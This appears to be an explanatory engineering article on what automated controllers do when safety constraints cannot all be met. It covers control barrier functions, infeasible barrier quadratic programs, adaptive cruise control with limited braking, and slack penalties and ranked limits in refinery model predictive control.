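# What automated controllers do when safety constraints cannot all be met

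## Constraints, feasible actions and why they run out

An automated controller is a program or device that measures a machine many times a second and each time chooses what its motors, brakes or valves should do next. Examples include cruise control, autopilots and the systems that run robot arms and chemical plants. Most controllers have to carry out a task while keeping the machine from doing damage. Engineers write the safety part as a list of constraints, which are conditions the controller must keep, such as a minimum distance to a person or a maximum pressure in a tank. Usually many actions satisfy the whole list and the controller picks the one that suits the task best, but sometimes no action satisfies every constraint.

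In control theory, a machine's state is the set of numbers that describes it at a given moment, such as its position and speed. The action is whatever the controller can set, such as a braking force. Every motor or brake has a strongest and a weakest setting, and these actuator limits rule out some actions. The feasible set contains every action that is within these limits and satisfies every constraint. If that set is empty, the constraints are infeasible.

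The feasible set shrinks and grows as the machine moves. A vehicle heading for a wall at 10 metres per second, with brakes that can slow it by at most 5 metres per second every second, needs 10 metres to stop. At 30 metres from the wall, the controller has many safe actions. If the vehicle is still moving at that speed at 10 metres, the only safe action is full braking, and at 6 metres there is none, even though the vehicle has not yet hit the wall. Kim (2026), in *Is Your Safe Controller Actually Safe?*, a tutorial on safety guarantees that rest on unchecked assumptions, gives the general rule that a vehicle at distance p, approaching at speed v with maximum deceleration u_max, can still stop only if p ≥ v²/(2·u_max).

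So a constraint on position alone comes too late, because the vehicle satisfies it right up to the impact. Looking a step or two ahead is not much better. Kim simulated a robot with inertia among ten obstacles and required only that its predicted position a moment later be free of collision. The robot crashed in 87 to 93 percent of trials, depending on its top speed. The controller needs a condition that restricts its actions while it can still avoid a collision.

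### Barrier functions and the barrier quadratic program

A control barrier function (CBF) supplies such a condition. It is a function h of the state that is zero or positive where the system is safe and negative where it is not. In the simplest cases h is just the distance to an obstacle. The controller then limits how fast h may fall:

dh/dt ≥ −α(h)

Here α is an increasing function that equals zero when h equals zero. Engineers usually choose a constant multiple, α·h, and call the constant the gain. h is a CBF only if, at every state in the region where the engineer claims safety, some action within the actuator limits satisfies the inequality.

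Suppose a slow robot can set its speed directly, h is its distance from a wall in metres, and the gain α is 1 per second. The robot may approach at up to 10 metres per second when it is 10 metres away, 3 when it is 3 metres away, and 0.5 when it is half a metre away. At the wall it may not approach at all. Because the permitted approach speed falls with h, h can shrink towards zero but never go below it. At time t, h is at least h(0)·e^(−αt), which is never negative if h(0) was not. The same condition also corrects small violations, as Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019) point out in *Control Barrier Functions*, the standard survey of the method. If noise or a modelling error pushes the state slightly outside the safe set, h is negative, the right-hand side of the inequality turns positive, and the condition drives the state back in.

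The inequality rules actions out but does not choose among the rest. For that, engineers start from the nominal command, the action that the task controller or a learned policy would take if no safety constraint applied. At every control step a small optimisation finds the allowed action closest to it:

minimise ‖u − u_nominal‖², subject to the barrier constraints and the actuator limits

This is a quadratic program, or barrier QP, because the objective is quadratic and the constraints are linear in the action u. If the robot above has a nominal command of 4 metres per second, the program leaves the command unchanged at 10 metres from the wall and cuts it to 3 metres per second at 3 metres. The filter is appealing because it interferes only when it must, and an engineer can put it behind almost any task controller. *Representing Differential Inclusions as Monads* (2026) still uses the program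 in essentially this form.

### Sets that a controller can keep

The guarantee depends on the barrier QP having a solution at every step. Whether a solution can exist depends first on the safe set and the machine, before anyone chooses a gain. A set of states is controlled invariant if, from every state in it, some allowed sequence of actions keeps the system inside. For a vehicle with momentum, the set of states where the distance to the wall is not negative is not controlled invariant. Kim gives the example of a vehicle that is at the wall and moving into it at the speed of light. The vehicle satisfies the position constraint at that instant, but no brake can keep it in the set.

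The test for controlled invariance goes back to the Japanese mathematician Mitio Nagumo in 1942. It applies only at the boundary of the set, where h equals zero. The system can stay in the set if, at every boundary point, some allowed action makes dh/dt zero or positive. If there is even one boundary point where every allowed action makes h fall, a system that reaches it will leave the set. (The theorem also requires h to have a non-zero slope at the boundary, which practical choices of h mostly do.) Ames and colleagues describe how later researchers extended the test to the interior of the set. Some early versions did not allow h to fall anywhere in the set, which is far stricter than safety requires. The modern inequality lets h fall, but limits how fast it can fall more tightly as the system nears the boundary.

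The vehicle and wall example can be fixed by including speed in the definition of safety. While the vehicle approaches the wall, h is defined as distance minus stopping distance, p − v²/(2·u_max). Then h is negative in every state from which the vehicle cannot stop in time, and full braking keeps h nonnegative from every other state. Ames and colleagues give a general method of this type. They start with a known evasive manoeuvre, such as hard braking or a swerve, and set h for each state to the smallest margin that would occur during the manoeuvre from that state.

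Some machines always have a safe action available. A robot arm that follows speed commands closely can stop, which is always safe if nothing around it moves. Kim's simulated arm, modelled this way, had no collisions and no infeasible steps in any trial, even under the crude look-ahead rule that failed badly for the robot with inertia. Kim rightly concludes that demonstrations on such models are poor evidence about heavier or faster machines. Stopping may also be unsafe when obstacles move, since a forklift, for example, can hit a stationary arm.

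### Two diagnoses of an empty feasible set

*On the Degree of Safety* (Lin, Pasqualetti and Egerstedt, 2026) distinguishes two reasons why a barrier QP can have no solution. Intrinsic infeasibility occurs when the safe set is not controlled invariant, meaning that somewhere on its boundary the available control authority is too weak to keep the state inside. No choice of h or α for that set can then work. Representational infeasibility occurs when the state can be kept in the set, but the chosen h or α makes the inequality too strict somewhere inside. An infeasible QP therefore does not always mean that the machine is in danger, or that somebody should adjust the gain.

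Their example of representational infeasibility has a single number x as its state and is small enough to work by hand. With their constant ν set to 1, the system is

dx/dt = x(1 − x²) + x·u, with u between −0.25 and 0.25

and the safe set is every x from −1 to 1. With no action at all, x drifts away from zero towards 1 or −1, slows down and settles there. Take h = 1 − x². At the boundary h is zero and dh/dt works out as −2u, so u = −0.25 gives +0.5, and the set passes Nagumo's test with room to spare.

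Now look at the interior point where x² = 0.5, so that h is also 0.5. There dh/dt equals −(0.5 + u).

- With a gain of 0.5, the inequality reads −(0.5 + u) ≥ −0.25, which means u ≤ −0.25. The actuator can just deliver that. This is the tightest point in the whole set, so the gain of 0.5 works everywhere.
- With a gain of 0.25, the inequality reads −(0.5 + u) ≥ −0.125, which means u ≤ −0.375. The actuator cannot deliver that, and the barrier QP has no solution. The same thing happens for every x whose size lies between about 0.42 and 0.83.

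The machine and the safe set are the same in both cases. The smaller gain requires the system to approach the boundary more slowly than its actuator can manage, in a region where a faster approach would be safe. Lin and colleagues plot a run in which the program is infeasible for a while but the state never leaves the safe set. Changing h can also fix the problem. At a gain of 0.375, the function 1 − x² fails, but 1 − x⁴, which describes the same interval, works. At x² = 0.5, 1 − x⁴ requires only u ≤ −0.22 or so.

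Their example of intrinsic infeasibility is a vehicle with momentum in a corridor between two walls, with a safe set that constrains only position. They ran it with a gain of 4, then with a switch from 4 to 8 when the program first became infeasible, and then with maximum braking from the start. The vehicle left the corridor in all three runs. The higher gain briefly made the program feasible again, which is arguably worse than no improvement, because a controller that finds solutions again appears to be fixed. As with the single wall, the fix was a safe set that limits speed according to the remaining distance.

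Lin and colleagues measure the shortfall with the invariance authority demand, the largest fraction of full actuator strength needed at any boundary point to stop the state from leaving the set. If the value is 1 or below, the set is controlled invariant. A value of 1.3 would mean that the actuators need 30 percent more strength. In the scalar example the value is zero, because the drift falls to zero at the boundary. For the wall with a constraint on distance alone, the value is infinite. Braking at the wall changes the speed but cannot undo the motion already under way, so stronger brakes would not make that set controlled invariant. The set based on stopping distance has a value of exactly 1, so it is controlled invariant but leaves no braking in reserve.

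The paper also warns against reading the value of h as a safety margin. Its first theorem shows that an engineer can take any valid CBF, change its values at any finite number of interior states to any positive numbers, and still have a valid CBF for the same set. A state with h = 5 is therefore not necessarily safer than one with h = 2.

The diagnosis is good but may be hard to apply to a real machine. Lin and colleagues concede that telling the two failures apart can take as much computation as verifying a CBF. The advice about gains can also mislead. Their scalar example supports a larger gain, while Kim's simulations of the robot with inertia seem to support a smaller one. In those simulations, gains of 1 and 2 produced no collisions at any speed, but a gain of 5 with a top speed of 3 metres per second produced collisions in 82 percent of trials.

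*Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) provides what is needed to reconcile them. When h depends on position and the action changes only acceleration, the method uses two gains. The first determines which states the controller treats as admissible. Raising the second only loosens the constraint on the action in those states. Kim raised both together. If the obstacle is a wall, a first gain of 5 allows the robot to approach at 5 metres per second from 1 metre away, but a robot with Kim's acceleration limit of 5 metres per second squared needs 2.5 metres to stop from that speed.

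Kim's table also lists 31 collisions and no infeasible trials out of 100 at a gain of 3 and a top speed of 2 metres per second. The absence of infeasible trials is therefore weak evidence that a controller is safe.

### Constraints that exclude each other

So far each failure has involved the limits of the machine and a single constraint or safe set. A controller with several constraints can also run out of actions because the constraints conflict, meaning that it can satisfy each one alone but not all of them together. Suppose a cart on a track has a person ahead of it and a second cart closing in from behind. It must slow by at least 2 metres per second squared to keep clear of the person, but by no more than 1 to keep clear of the cart behind. The brakes can meet either requirement, but no single deceleration meets both. Such conflicts are common for teams of robots in narrow aisles.

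Mousavi and colleagues turn this into an exact test for constraints that act on the same direction of control, as both do here. Each constraint sets either a lower or an upper bound on the same quantity, and the actuator's limits add two more bounds. The barrier QP has a solution only if the largest lower bound does not exceed the smallest upper bound. Constraints that act on independent directions, such as one on steering and one on braking, can conflict only when the actuators have limits, as real ones do. *Compositions of Multiple Control Barrier Functions Under Input Constraints* (2022) illustrates a case in which some actions satisfy two barrier constraints, but the actuators cannot produce any of them.

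Opposed constraints need not conflict. In the corridor of Lin and colleagues, one wall sets a lower bound on sideways acceleration and the other an upper bound. With equal gains, the upper bound always exceeds the lower by the same positive amount, so some acceleration always satisfies both. The controller runs out of feasible actions there when the actuator is too weak to produce any acceleration in that range.

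Some conflicts between constraints are intrinsic, while others result from how the constraints are represented. An intrinsic conflict can arise when two sets are each controlled invariant but their intersection is not, and no tuning can remove it. In other cases, the constraints conflict only because the gains make them stricter than necessary. For linear systems, Mousavi and colleagues show how to compute the smallest common final gain that removes such a conflict, or establish that none exists.

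It is harder to say how often conflicts matter in practice, but Kim's study of a simulated robot moving through a crowd gives some indication. Among 20 moving obstacles, a learned policy collided in 19.4 percent of 500 episodes. Adding a barrier QP behind the same policy cut that to 10.8 percent. Kim notes that the remaining collisions are consistent both with constraints that become incompatible under limited actuation and with sampling and numerical error. The study does not separate these causes.

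### What the solver returns

A barrier QP runs on general-purpose optimisation software, which can return a least bad action only if an engineer has defined one in the problem. The documentation of CVXPY, a Python package for optimisation, gives the example of finding the smallest x such that x ≥ 1 and x ≤ 0. The package reports the status "infeasible", gives the optimal value as infinity and supplies no new value for x. OSQP's *Status values and errors*, the reference page for a widely used solver of quadratic programs, lists "primal infeasible" as exit code 3. The solver can also return a certificate of infeasibility, a set of weights for combining the constraints into a contradiction. In the CVXPY example, adding the two constraints gives 0 ≥ 1. This proof that no solution exists is useful to an engineer afterwards, but it doesn't give a vehicle an action when it has a hundredth of a second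 to brake or not.

Kim says that at this point the controller is "undefined", which is mathematically correct. *Feasibility Evaluation of Quadratic Programs for Constrained Control* (2025) likewise treats feasibility as necessary for deriving any action. But the machine keeps moving, and its actuators still do something. Model predictive control plans a short way ahead at every step. When its quadratic program is infeasible, the MathWorks block for this method holds its most recent output and sets a status signal to −1. Holding the last value may be harmless for a valve in a slow process, but a vehicle that was braking gently when the program failed would keep braking gently. Lin and colleagues instead programmed their simulated vehicle to brake fully whenever the program became infeasible. Both responses are safety decisions, even though a project team may have kept the default without considering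 it.

Engineers have four main ways to make that decision deliberately. They can redesign the constraints so that the machine never reaches a state where they cannot all be met. They can add a slack variable, the amount by which a constraint may be violated, and penalise it in the objective. They can rank the constraints so that the controller gives up the lower-ranked ones first. Or they can prepare a backup manoeuvre, a sequence of actions within the actuator limits that leads to a state where safety can be kept, and have the controller switch to it while it can still work.

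## Cruise control with limited brakes

Ordinary cruise control holds a car at a speed the driver sets. Adaptive cruise control also measures the distance to the vehicle ahead, usually by radar, and slows the car when that vehicle is slower. The barrier QP grew out of this problem. *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs with Application to Adaptive Cruise Control* (Ames, Grizzle and Tabuada, 2014) developed the method for a lead car at constant speed. *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (Ames, Xu and colleagues, 2017) extended it to a lead car that speeds up and slows down.

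The safety requirement is a driving-school rule called "half the speedometer": the gap in metres must be at least half the speed in kilometres per hour. With the speed v in metres per second and the gap D in metres, this becomes D ≥ 1.8v, so the barrier function is

h = D − 1.8v

At 30 metres per second (108 kilometres per hour), the rule requires a distance of 54 metres. The controller should also bring the car to the set speed. It may not accelerate or brake harder than a chosen fraction of gravity, which is 0.3 g in the 2014 paper. The speed goal is one of the program's constraints, so there is no separate nominal command, and the objective favours gentle acceleration.

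The 2014 program used a function that grows without limit as h approaches zero. The 2017 paper added the condition from the previous section, dh/dt ≥ −α(h), partly because unbounded values are awkward to handle on the small computers in vehicles. The newer form also gave smoother commands in the paper's simulations.

### Why only the speed goal has slack

The program measures the distance from the set speed as V = (v − v_set)² and asks V to shrink at a fixed rate:

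dV/dt ≤ −cV + δ

The program chooses the slack variable δ along with the wheel force, and the objective penalises δ. In the 2014 simulation, the car starts at 20 metres per second with a set speed of 24 and c = 10. If δ were fixed at zero, the inequality would require an acceleration of 20 metres per second squared, about twice gravity. A strict speed goal can therefore be impossible to meet on an empty road. Behind a slower car, it would also conflict with the headway rule, and Ames and colleagues note that the program would then have no solution.

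The headway rule has no slack. Slack would let the program shorten the gap to get closer to the set speed, and a car that follows too closely may hit something, whereas missing the set speed only makes it arrive later. (Controllers in chemical plants often allow this kind of trade, as the next section explains.) The weight on δ was 0.00001 in the 2014 simulations and 100 in those of 2017. It affects how hard the car pursues the set speed, but no value of it permits a shorter gap than the headway rule allows.

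If the wheel force had no limit, the program would always have a solution. Braking raises h at once, because every metre per second the car loses reduces the required gap by 1.8 metres, so some force would always satisfy the headway condition. But real cars have limited wheel force, and the program treats that limit as a hard constraint too. There may then be no force that satisfies both constraints, and slack on the speed goal can't fix that.

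Some recent work also makes reaching the goal a hard constraint. *Reach-Stabilize Control of Control-Affine Systems with Unknown Affine Parameters* (2026) enforces both safety and progress to a target without slack, for machines whose parameters the controller must estimate as it runs. The paper states that its program may be infeasible, and its main theorem assumes feasibility.

### Two cars that cannot brake hard enough

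Let the lead car hold a constant speed, ignore air drag, and write a for the car's own acceleration. Then dh/dt = v_lead − v − 1.8a. With the condition dh/dt ≥ −γh, the controller needs

a ≤ (v_lead − v + γh) / 1.8

and the brakes can deliver at most 0.3 g, or 2.94 metres per second squared.

Suppose a car is travelling at 30 metres per second, 59 metres behind a lead car travelling at 10. The headway rule requires 54 metres, so h is 5. With γ = 1 per second, the right-hand side is (−20 + 5)/1.8, or about −8.3. The brakes cannot slow the car that quickly, so the program has no solution. If the controller brakes as hard as it is allowed to anyway, the car breaks the headway rule after about a third of a second. It would need 68 metres of closing distance to match the lead car's speed, but the gap is only 59, so the cars collide after about 4.3 seconds at a relative speed of about 7.3 metres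 per second.

In another case, the car is travelling at 22 metres per second, 59.6 metres behind a lead car travelling at 16, so h is 20. The gain γ is now 0.02, which is very cautious. The right-hand side is (−6 + 0.4)/1.8, or about −3.1, and the program again has no solution. But the car is never in danger, because under full braking h falls by less than 0.1 metres over a quarter of a second and then rises.

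Lin and colleagues define intrinsic and representational infeasibility for whole safe sets, and by their definition the headway set is intrinsically infeasible. On its boundary, full braking keeps h from falling only if the closing speed is at most 1.8 × 2.94, or about 5.3 metres per second. At a closing speed of 20 metres per second, the car would have to brake at 11.1 metres per second squared, which is more than the acceleration due to gravity. The same distinction can be applied to a single state by checking whether any allowed sequence of actions keeps h from becoming negative. No sequence does so for the car at 30 metres per second, so its infeasibility is intrinsic. Full braking is enough for the car at 22 metres per second, so its infeasibility is representational and comes from the gain.

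The car at 22 metres per second needs the gain γ raised only to 0.036, and from there it can brake within its limits and keep its headway. With γ = 3, the program also has a solution for the car at 30 metres per second, which is to brake at 2.8 metres per second squared, but that solution disappears within a hundredth of a second because h is falling fast and the condition tightens as it falls.

The 0.3 g limit is "intrinsic" only in a qualified sense, because Ames and colleagues chose it for the driver's convenience, and they say such limits are typically far below what a car can manage in an emergency. The car travelling at 30 metres per second would need to brake at 3.4 metres per second squared (about 0.35 g) to avoid the collision, and at 6.6 (about 0.67 g) to keep the full headway. An ordinary car can brake that hard on a dry road. A program that treats comfort as a hard constraint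 gives it the same priority as avoiding a crash, even though nobody decided that it should. On ice, the car might be physically unable to brake harder than 0.3 g, and then changing the priorities would not help.

### Subtracting the braking distance

As with the vehicle and the wall, the remedy is a smaller safe set, and for the headway rule a few lines of algebra give its barrier function. Write b for the braking limit of 2.94 and w for the closing speed v − v_lead. Under full braking, h changes at the rate −w + 1.8b, so it keeps falling as long as w exceeds 1.8b. Call the excess s = w − 1.8b. Braking reduces s by b every second, so h stops falling after s/b seconds, having lost s²/(2b) on the way. Subtracting that future loss in advance gives

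h_repaired = D − 1.8v − (v − v_lead − 1.8·2.94)² / (2·2.94)

whenever the bracket is positive, and plain D − 1.8v otherwise. For the car at 30 metres per second the subtracted term is 36.8 metres and the result is −31.8. That state is outside the new safe set, and the controller should have started braking long before. For the car at 22 the term is under 0.1 metres and the result is 19.9.

The 2014 paper uses a slightly different formula, which subtracts (v − v_lead)²/(2b), without the 1.8b in the bracket, because it requires enough room to match the lead car's speed and still have the headway required at the car's present, higher speed. This is stricter than necessary, and at a closing speed of 10 metres per second it keeps the car about 13 metres further back. Taken literally, the formula also subtracts distance when the car is slower than the one ahead and the gap is growing. In 2017,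 Ames and colleagues described two barriers. The "conservative" one reduces to the 2014 formula when the car is closing on a lead car at constant speed. The "optimal" one gives the largest safe set compatible with the force limits if drag is ignored, and for a lead car at constant speed it is identical to the repaired barrier derived above.

Both worked as intended in simulation. In the 2014 paper, the car started at 20 metres per second, 100 metres behind a lead car travelling at 13.9 metres per second. Without the braking-distance barrier and the force limits, the car kept its headway but exceeded 0.3 g when accelerating and when braking. With them, it stayed within 0.3 g, began braking earlier and followed at a greater distance. The results were similar in the 2017 runs, which used a limit of 0.25 g and a lead car of varying speed. In those runs, the optimal barrier allowed closer following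 than the conservative one.

Some of the extra distance in the conservative formula provides a useful reserve of braking. At the edge of the 2014 set, a car closing at 20 metres per second needs only 79 percent of the allowed braking. A fast-closing car at the edge of the repaired set, like one at the edge of the stopping-distance set for the wall, has no braking in reserve for a wet patch or a late radar reading.

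Everything so far also depends on what the lead car does. A car travelling at 22 metres per second, 59.6 metres behind a lead car travelling at 16, can avoid a collision if the lead car holds its speed. If the lead car instead makes an emergency stop at 0.8 g, it stops in 16 metres. The following car, still limited to 0.3 g, needs 82 metres to stop and has about 76, so it hits the lead car. The 2017 barriers account for this by including a worst-case deceleration for the lead car. The harder the assumed braking, the longer the gap the car must keep on every ordinary trip.

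The 2017 paper acknowledges two further limits. The safety theorem requires the controller's commands to vary continuously, but the paper's proof that they do does not cover the program once force limits are added. The paper also leaves open how to find such barriers for machines in general. The cruise control formula exists because the best evasive action, braking, is obvious.

### Constraining the approach to infeasibility

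Xiao, Belta and Cassandras (2020), in *Sufficient Conditions for Feasibility of Optimal Control Problems Using Control Barrier Functions*, keep the original barrier and add a second constraint, which they call a feasibility constraint. Its job is to keep the car out of states where the barrier condition asks for more braking than the car has. For the headway rule such a constraint is easy to write down. The condition is within reach of the brakes as long as

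v − v_lead ≤ 5.3 + γh

The controller must now enforce this inequality too. It does so with another barrier condition, which might also require more braking than the car can provide. A third constraint could protect the second, but it might need a fourth. Xiao and colleagues avoid this regress by choosing the gain of the added condition so that the condition equals the original one plus a remainder. If the remainder is never negative, any action that satisfies the original condition also satisfies the added one, so the two cannot conflict. The controller then only has to keep the remainder from becoming negative.

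In cruise control, the remainder is a cap on speed. Applied to the headway rule above, the method limits the closing speed to 5.3 + 2.94/γ metres per second. With γ = 1 that is about 8.2 metres per second, so behind a lead car travelling at 10 metres per second, the car may not exceed about 18.2 metres per second. The cap does not depend on distance, so it is the same 60 metres behind the lead car as it would be at 600.

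The paper's own simulation uses a fixed minimum gap of 10 metres in place of the headway rule, a braking limit of 0.4 g, a lead car at 13.9 metres per second and a set speed of 24. The constraint needs two gains because it is on position alone. With gains of 1 and 2, the cap is 19.8 metres per second, so the car never reaches its set speed. Gains of 0.5 and 1 raise the cap to 25.7, and the car does reach its set speed. The first gain explains most of this difference. At 1, it lets the car close at 10.1 metres per second with only 10.1 metres beyond the minimum gap, but braking from that closing speed takes 13 metres. At 0.5, the car must have 20.2 metres beyond the minimum gap, so it has to begin slowing further back.

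The guarantee requires the car to start in a feasible state and below the cap, and it assumes that the lead car drives at constant speed. For other machines, a suitable remainder may not exist. If there are several safety constraints, their feasibility constraints must also be compatible with one another. The feasibility condition is sufficient but not necessary, so it also rules out some safe states. With γ = 0.02, the inequality above would forbid a car travelling at 22 metres per second from closing at 6 metres per second, to prevent a loss of less than 0.1 metres in h.

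Xiao and colleagues also report that the 2014 braking-distance approach can still leave the program infeasible, and their plots show it happening. This probably doesn't refute the approach, because they tested the formula with a fixed 10-metre gap and left out the original's 1.8v headway term. Without that term, the barrier has almost no braking in reserve, and it stops limiting acceleration at the moment the two cars' speeds match. Their simulation holds each action for a tenth of a second, long enough for a car accelerating towards its set speed to slip just outside the safe set, where full braking is no longer enough. The headway term would have prevented this. The result is better read as a warning about barriers with so little reserve when the controller acts only at intervals.

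### Gains that change while driving

Another family of methods keeps the safe set fixed and varies the gain. The same three researchers describe two versions in *Adaptive Control Barrier Functions* (2021). A parameter-adaptive barrier lets the gain change over time according to its own equation of motion, with a control input that the program chooses together with the wheel force. A relaxation-adaptive barrier subtracts a changing, non-negative quantity from h, which gives the car an extra margin that it can give up when braking force is limited. In both, a further term draws the added quantity back towards a preferred value. The paper tests them on cruise control with noise and changing road conditions. A fixed gain does worst in these conditions, because one tuned for dry asphalt may require more braking than a wet road allows. Both versions give the engineer more to tune and add variables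 to the program. Xiao and colleagues say that adaptive barriers improve feasibility but don't guarantee it.

Optimal-decay barriers, which Lin and colleagues list among the related remedies, are simpler. The condition becomes dh/dt ≥ −ωγh, where the program also chooses ω and is penalized for moving it from its usual value of, say, 1. Wherever h is positive, some allowed action satisfies the condition if ω is large enough, so the program always has a solution inside the safe set. For the car at 22 metres per second, an ω of 1.8 is enough, with no loss of safety. For the car at 30, an ω of 2.9 is enough at first, but the required value grows as h shrinks. After a third of a second h reaches zero, and ω has no effect because it multiplies zero. The method removes representational infeasibility but only delays the intrinsic kind, though logging ω would give some warning of it.

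Engineers can also learn a feasibility constraint when they cannot derive one. They run the controller in simulation from many starting states, label each run by whether the program stayed feasible, and fit a classifier to the labels. The classifier's boundary becomes the added constraint. This method needs no formula for the remainder and no insight into the best evasive action, but its guarantee is only statistical. The program can become infeasible in a state that the classifier wrongly accepts, and the car drives slower than necessary when the classifier wrongly rejects a state. The classifier also does not account for road conditions that the simulations left out.

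### Work from 2026

The newest results are more exact, but they tend not to address limited brakes. Mousavi and colleagues give a complete test for a barrier that keeps a linear system out of an ellipsoid, such as a zone around an obstacle. The test assumes unlimited inputs, so the program can fail only at states where the action has no immediate effect on h. The headway rule has no such states because braking always raises h, so with unlimited inputs its program would never fail.

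Uncertainty about the machine makes it harder to meet safety constraints with limited inputs. In *Reach-Stabilize Control of Control-Affine Systems with Unknown Affine Parameters*, the controller adds a margin to the barrier condition to account for this uncertainty. The margin is largest at the start, and the paper identifies it, together with the input limit, as a cause of infeasibility. A cruise controller that had to estimate the road's grip would have the same problem when starting out on a slippery road, because its margin would be widest while the available braking was weakest.

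Lin and colleagues come closest to the cruise control problem. They propose searching a family of candidate sets for the largest one, by volume or some other measure, that lies inside the original constraint and that the actuators can keep the system within. In their two-dimensional example, the search shrinks the set only in the direction where control is weak. The optimal barrier of 2017 does something similar for the car, since it removes nothing from the set at low closing speeds and more as they rise. For a machine without an obvious best manoeuvre, the engineer must still supply the family of candidates.

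## Slack variables in chemical plant control

The cruise controllers above have slack on the speed goal and none on the headway rule. Controllers in refineries and chemical plants usually have slack on the limits themselves, including limits on temperature and pressure. Many of these plants use model predictive control (MPC), a method that industry developed in the 1970s for refineries and power stations. *A survey of industrial model predictive control technology* (Qin and Badgwell, 2003) describes the products vendors were selling around 2000.

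An MPC controller contains a model of the plant. About once a minute, it reads the sensors, predicts how the plant will behave over a future period called the horizon, and chooses the sequence of valve movements with the best predicted result. It carries out only the first movement, then measures again and makes a new plan. In most products, the controller finds the plan by solving a quadratic program like the barrier QP, but for a sequence of actions instead of just one.

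Looking ahead helps the controller stay within its limits, but the controller deliberately works close to them because a plant is usually most profitable where several limits meet. A disturbance, such as a change in the feed, can then leave no valve movements that satisfy every limit. A stuck valve can have the same effect because the controller has one fewer valve to move. According to Qin and Badgwell, the version that Shell engineers published in 1983 included all the limits in a quadratic program but had no clear way to recover when the program was infeasible.

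Later products keep hard limits on inputs, since a valve cannot open beyond 100 percent, but add slack variables to the limits on outputs, such as temperatures. The objective typically penalises the square of the slack.

### One limit with slack

A problem with one unknown shows how the form of the penalty matters. Suppose the controller must minimise u² subject to u ≥ 1, which gives u = 1. The limit's multiplier is the rate at which the minimum of u² falls as the limit loosens. Loosening the limit to u ≥ 1 − s lowers the minimum to (1 − s)², which falls at a rate of 2 at s = 0, so the multiplier is 2.

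With slack, the program minimises u² plus a penalty on s, subject to u ≥ 1 − s and s ≥ 0.

- A linear penalty adds w·s. Each unit of violation costs w and saves at most 2, so with any w above 2 the program returns exactly u = 1. With w = 1 it returns u = 0.5.
- A quadratic penalty adds ρ·s². The minimum of u² + ρ(1 − u)² is at u = ρ/(1 + ρ), which is 0.909 for ρ = 10 and 0.990 for ρ = 100. No finite ρ gives u = 1, because the first sliver of violation costs almost nothing when squared but still saves cost at a rate of 2.

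A penalty is exact if the softened program returns the original solution whenever the original program has one. For convex problems like these, a linear penalty is exact if its weight exceeds the dual norm of the Lagrange multipliers. So if one weight multiplies the sum of all violations, it must exceed the largest multiplier, and if it multiplies only the largest violation, it must exceed the sum of the multipliers. *Soft Constraints and Exact Penalty Functions in Model Predictive Control* (Kerrigan and Maciejowski, 2000) applies this idea to MPC.

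The multipliers change with the state of the plant, so a weight that is large enough in one state may be too small in another. The limit u ≥ b has a multiplier of 2b, so a weight of 3 is enough when b = 1. If a disturbance raises b to 2, the multiplier rises to 4, and the program returns u = 1.5, which violates the limit even though it could be met. A safe weight has to exceed the largest multiplier in any state the plant might reach. Choosing an enormous weight is not a good solution, because very unequal weights can make the program numerically unreliable.

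### Two limits that conflict

Now suppose the limits are u ≥ 2 and u ≤ 1, and ignore the u² term. No value of u satisfies both limits, so the result depends on the weights.

With linear penalties of 10 on the first limit (u ≥ 2) and 1 on the second (u ≤ 1), moving u from 1 to 2 lowers the first penalty by 10 and raises the second by 1. The program therefore returns u = 2, which meets the first limit and breaks the second by 1. Weights of 1.1 and 1 give the same answer, because the result here depends only on which weight is larger. With quadratic penalties weighted 10 and 1, the program minimises 10(2 − u)² + (u − 1)² and returns u ≈ 1.91, which breaks the more important first limit by 0.09 and the second by 0.91.

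Qin and Badgwell criticise soft constraints because the controller violates every limit to some extent, even those that should never be violated. This criticism holds for quadratic penalties. With linear penalties, the controller can keep the important limit exactly, but only if the weights are right, which is hard to tell in a real plant.

The program can give up the most important limit even when that limit has the largest weight. One reason is that each weight multiplies the size of a violation, which depends on the units. For example, u ≥ 2 might have a linear weight of 10 and u ≤ 1 a weight of 1. If an engineer writes the second limit as 12u ≤ 12, the same violation counts twelve times as much, and the program returns u = 1, which violates the more important limit. The same happens if two separate limits each require u ≤ 1 and have weights of 6, because their penalties add up. In a plant,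 each valve moves several temperatures by different amounts, so nobody could spot such reversals by reading a list of weights.

### Ranked limits in a refinery

From the late 1980s, vendors let engineers rank the limits instead. HIECON and PFC, two controllers from the French company Adersa, drop the lowest-ranked hard output limits when the hard limits cannot all be met. DMC-plus, from Aspen Technology, optimises the outputs in order of rank and never worsens a higher-ranked one to improve a lower-ranked one.

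Dropping a limit is cruder than relaxing it. Suppose the controller drops u ≤ 1 in the example above, and the plant would make the most money at u = 5. The controller would then go to 5, whereas it would stop at 2 if it relaxed the limit only as far as necessary.

*Prioritized Constraints in Optimization-Based Control* (Arnström and Garofalo, 2025) describes several methods for relaxing limits in a strict order. Tyler and Morari (1999) expressed the ranking in propositional logic, which leads to a program with both yes-or-no and continuous variables. Kerrigan and Maciejowski (2002) used lexicographic order, in which a lower-ranked limit counts only among plans that are equally good on every higher-ranked one. Vada, Slupphaug and colleagues (2001), in *Linear MPC with Optimal Prioritized Infeasibility Handling*, get the same order from linear penalties by computing suitable weights in advance.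 While the plant runs, one linear program finds the smallest violations that respect the ranking. The usual quadratic program then plans the valve movements with the limits relaxed by those amounts.

Vada and colleagues tested this on a simulated fractionator, a column that separates gasoline and diesel from the output of a catalytic cracker. The controller acts every 30 seconds on five valves. It has nine ranked limits, which it may relax, and absolute limits, which it may not. Three of the quantities matter most for what happened:

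| Quantity | Normal value | Ranked limits | Absolute limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top vapour temperature | 107.0 °C | at most 107.5 (rank 1), at least 106.5 (rank 3) | 106 to 108 |
| Middle vapour temperature | 219.0 °C | at most 219.5 (rank 2), at least 218.5 (rank 4) | 218 to 221 |
| Valve in the middle cooling loop | 67.9% | at most 75 (rank 9) | 0 to 100 |

The other ranks limit the remaining four valves. The order is mostly economic, since gasoline is worth more than diesel and a high production rate is worth more than saved energy.

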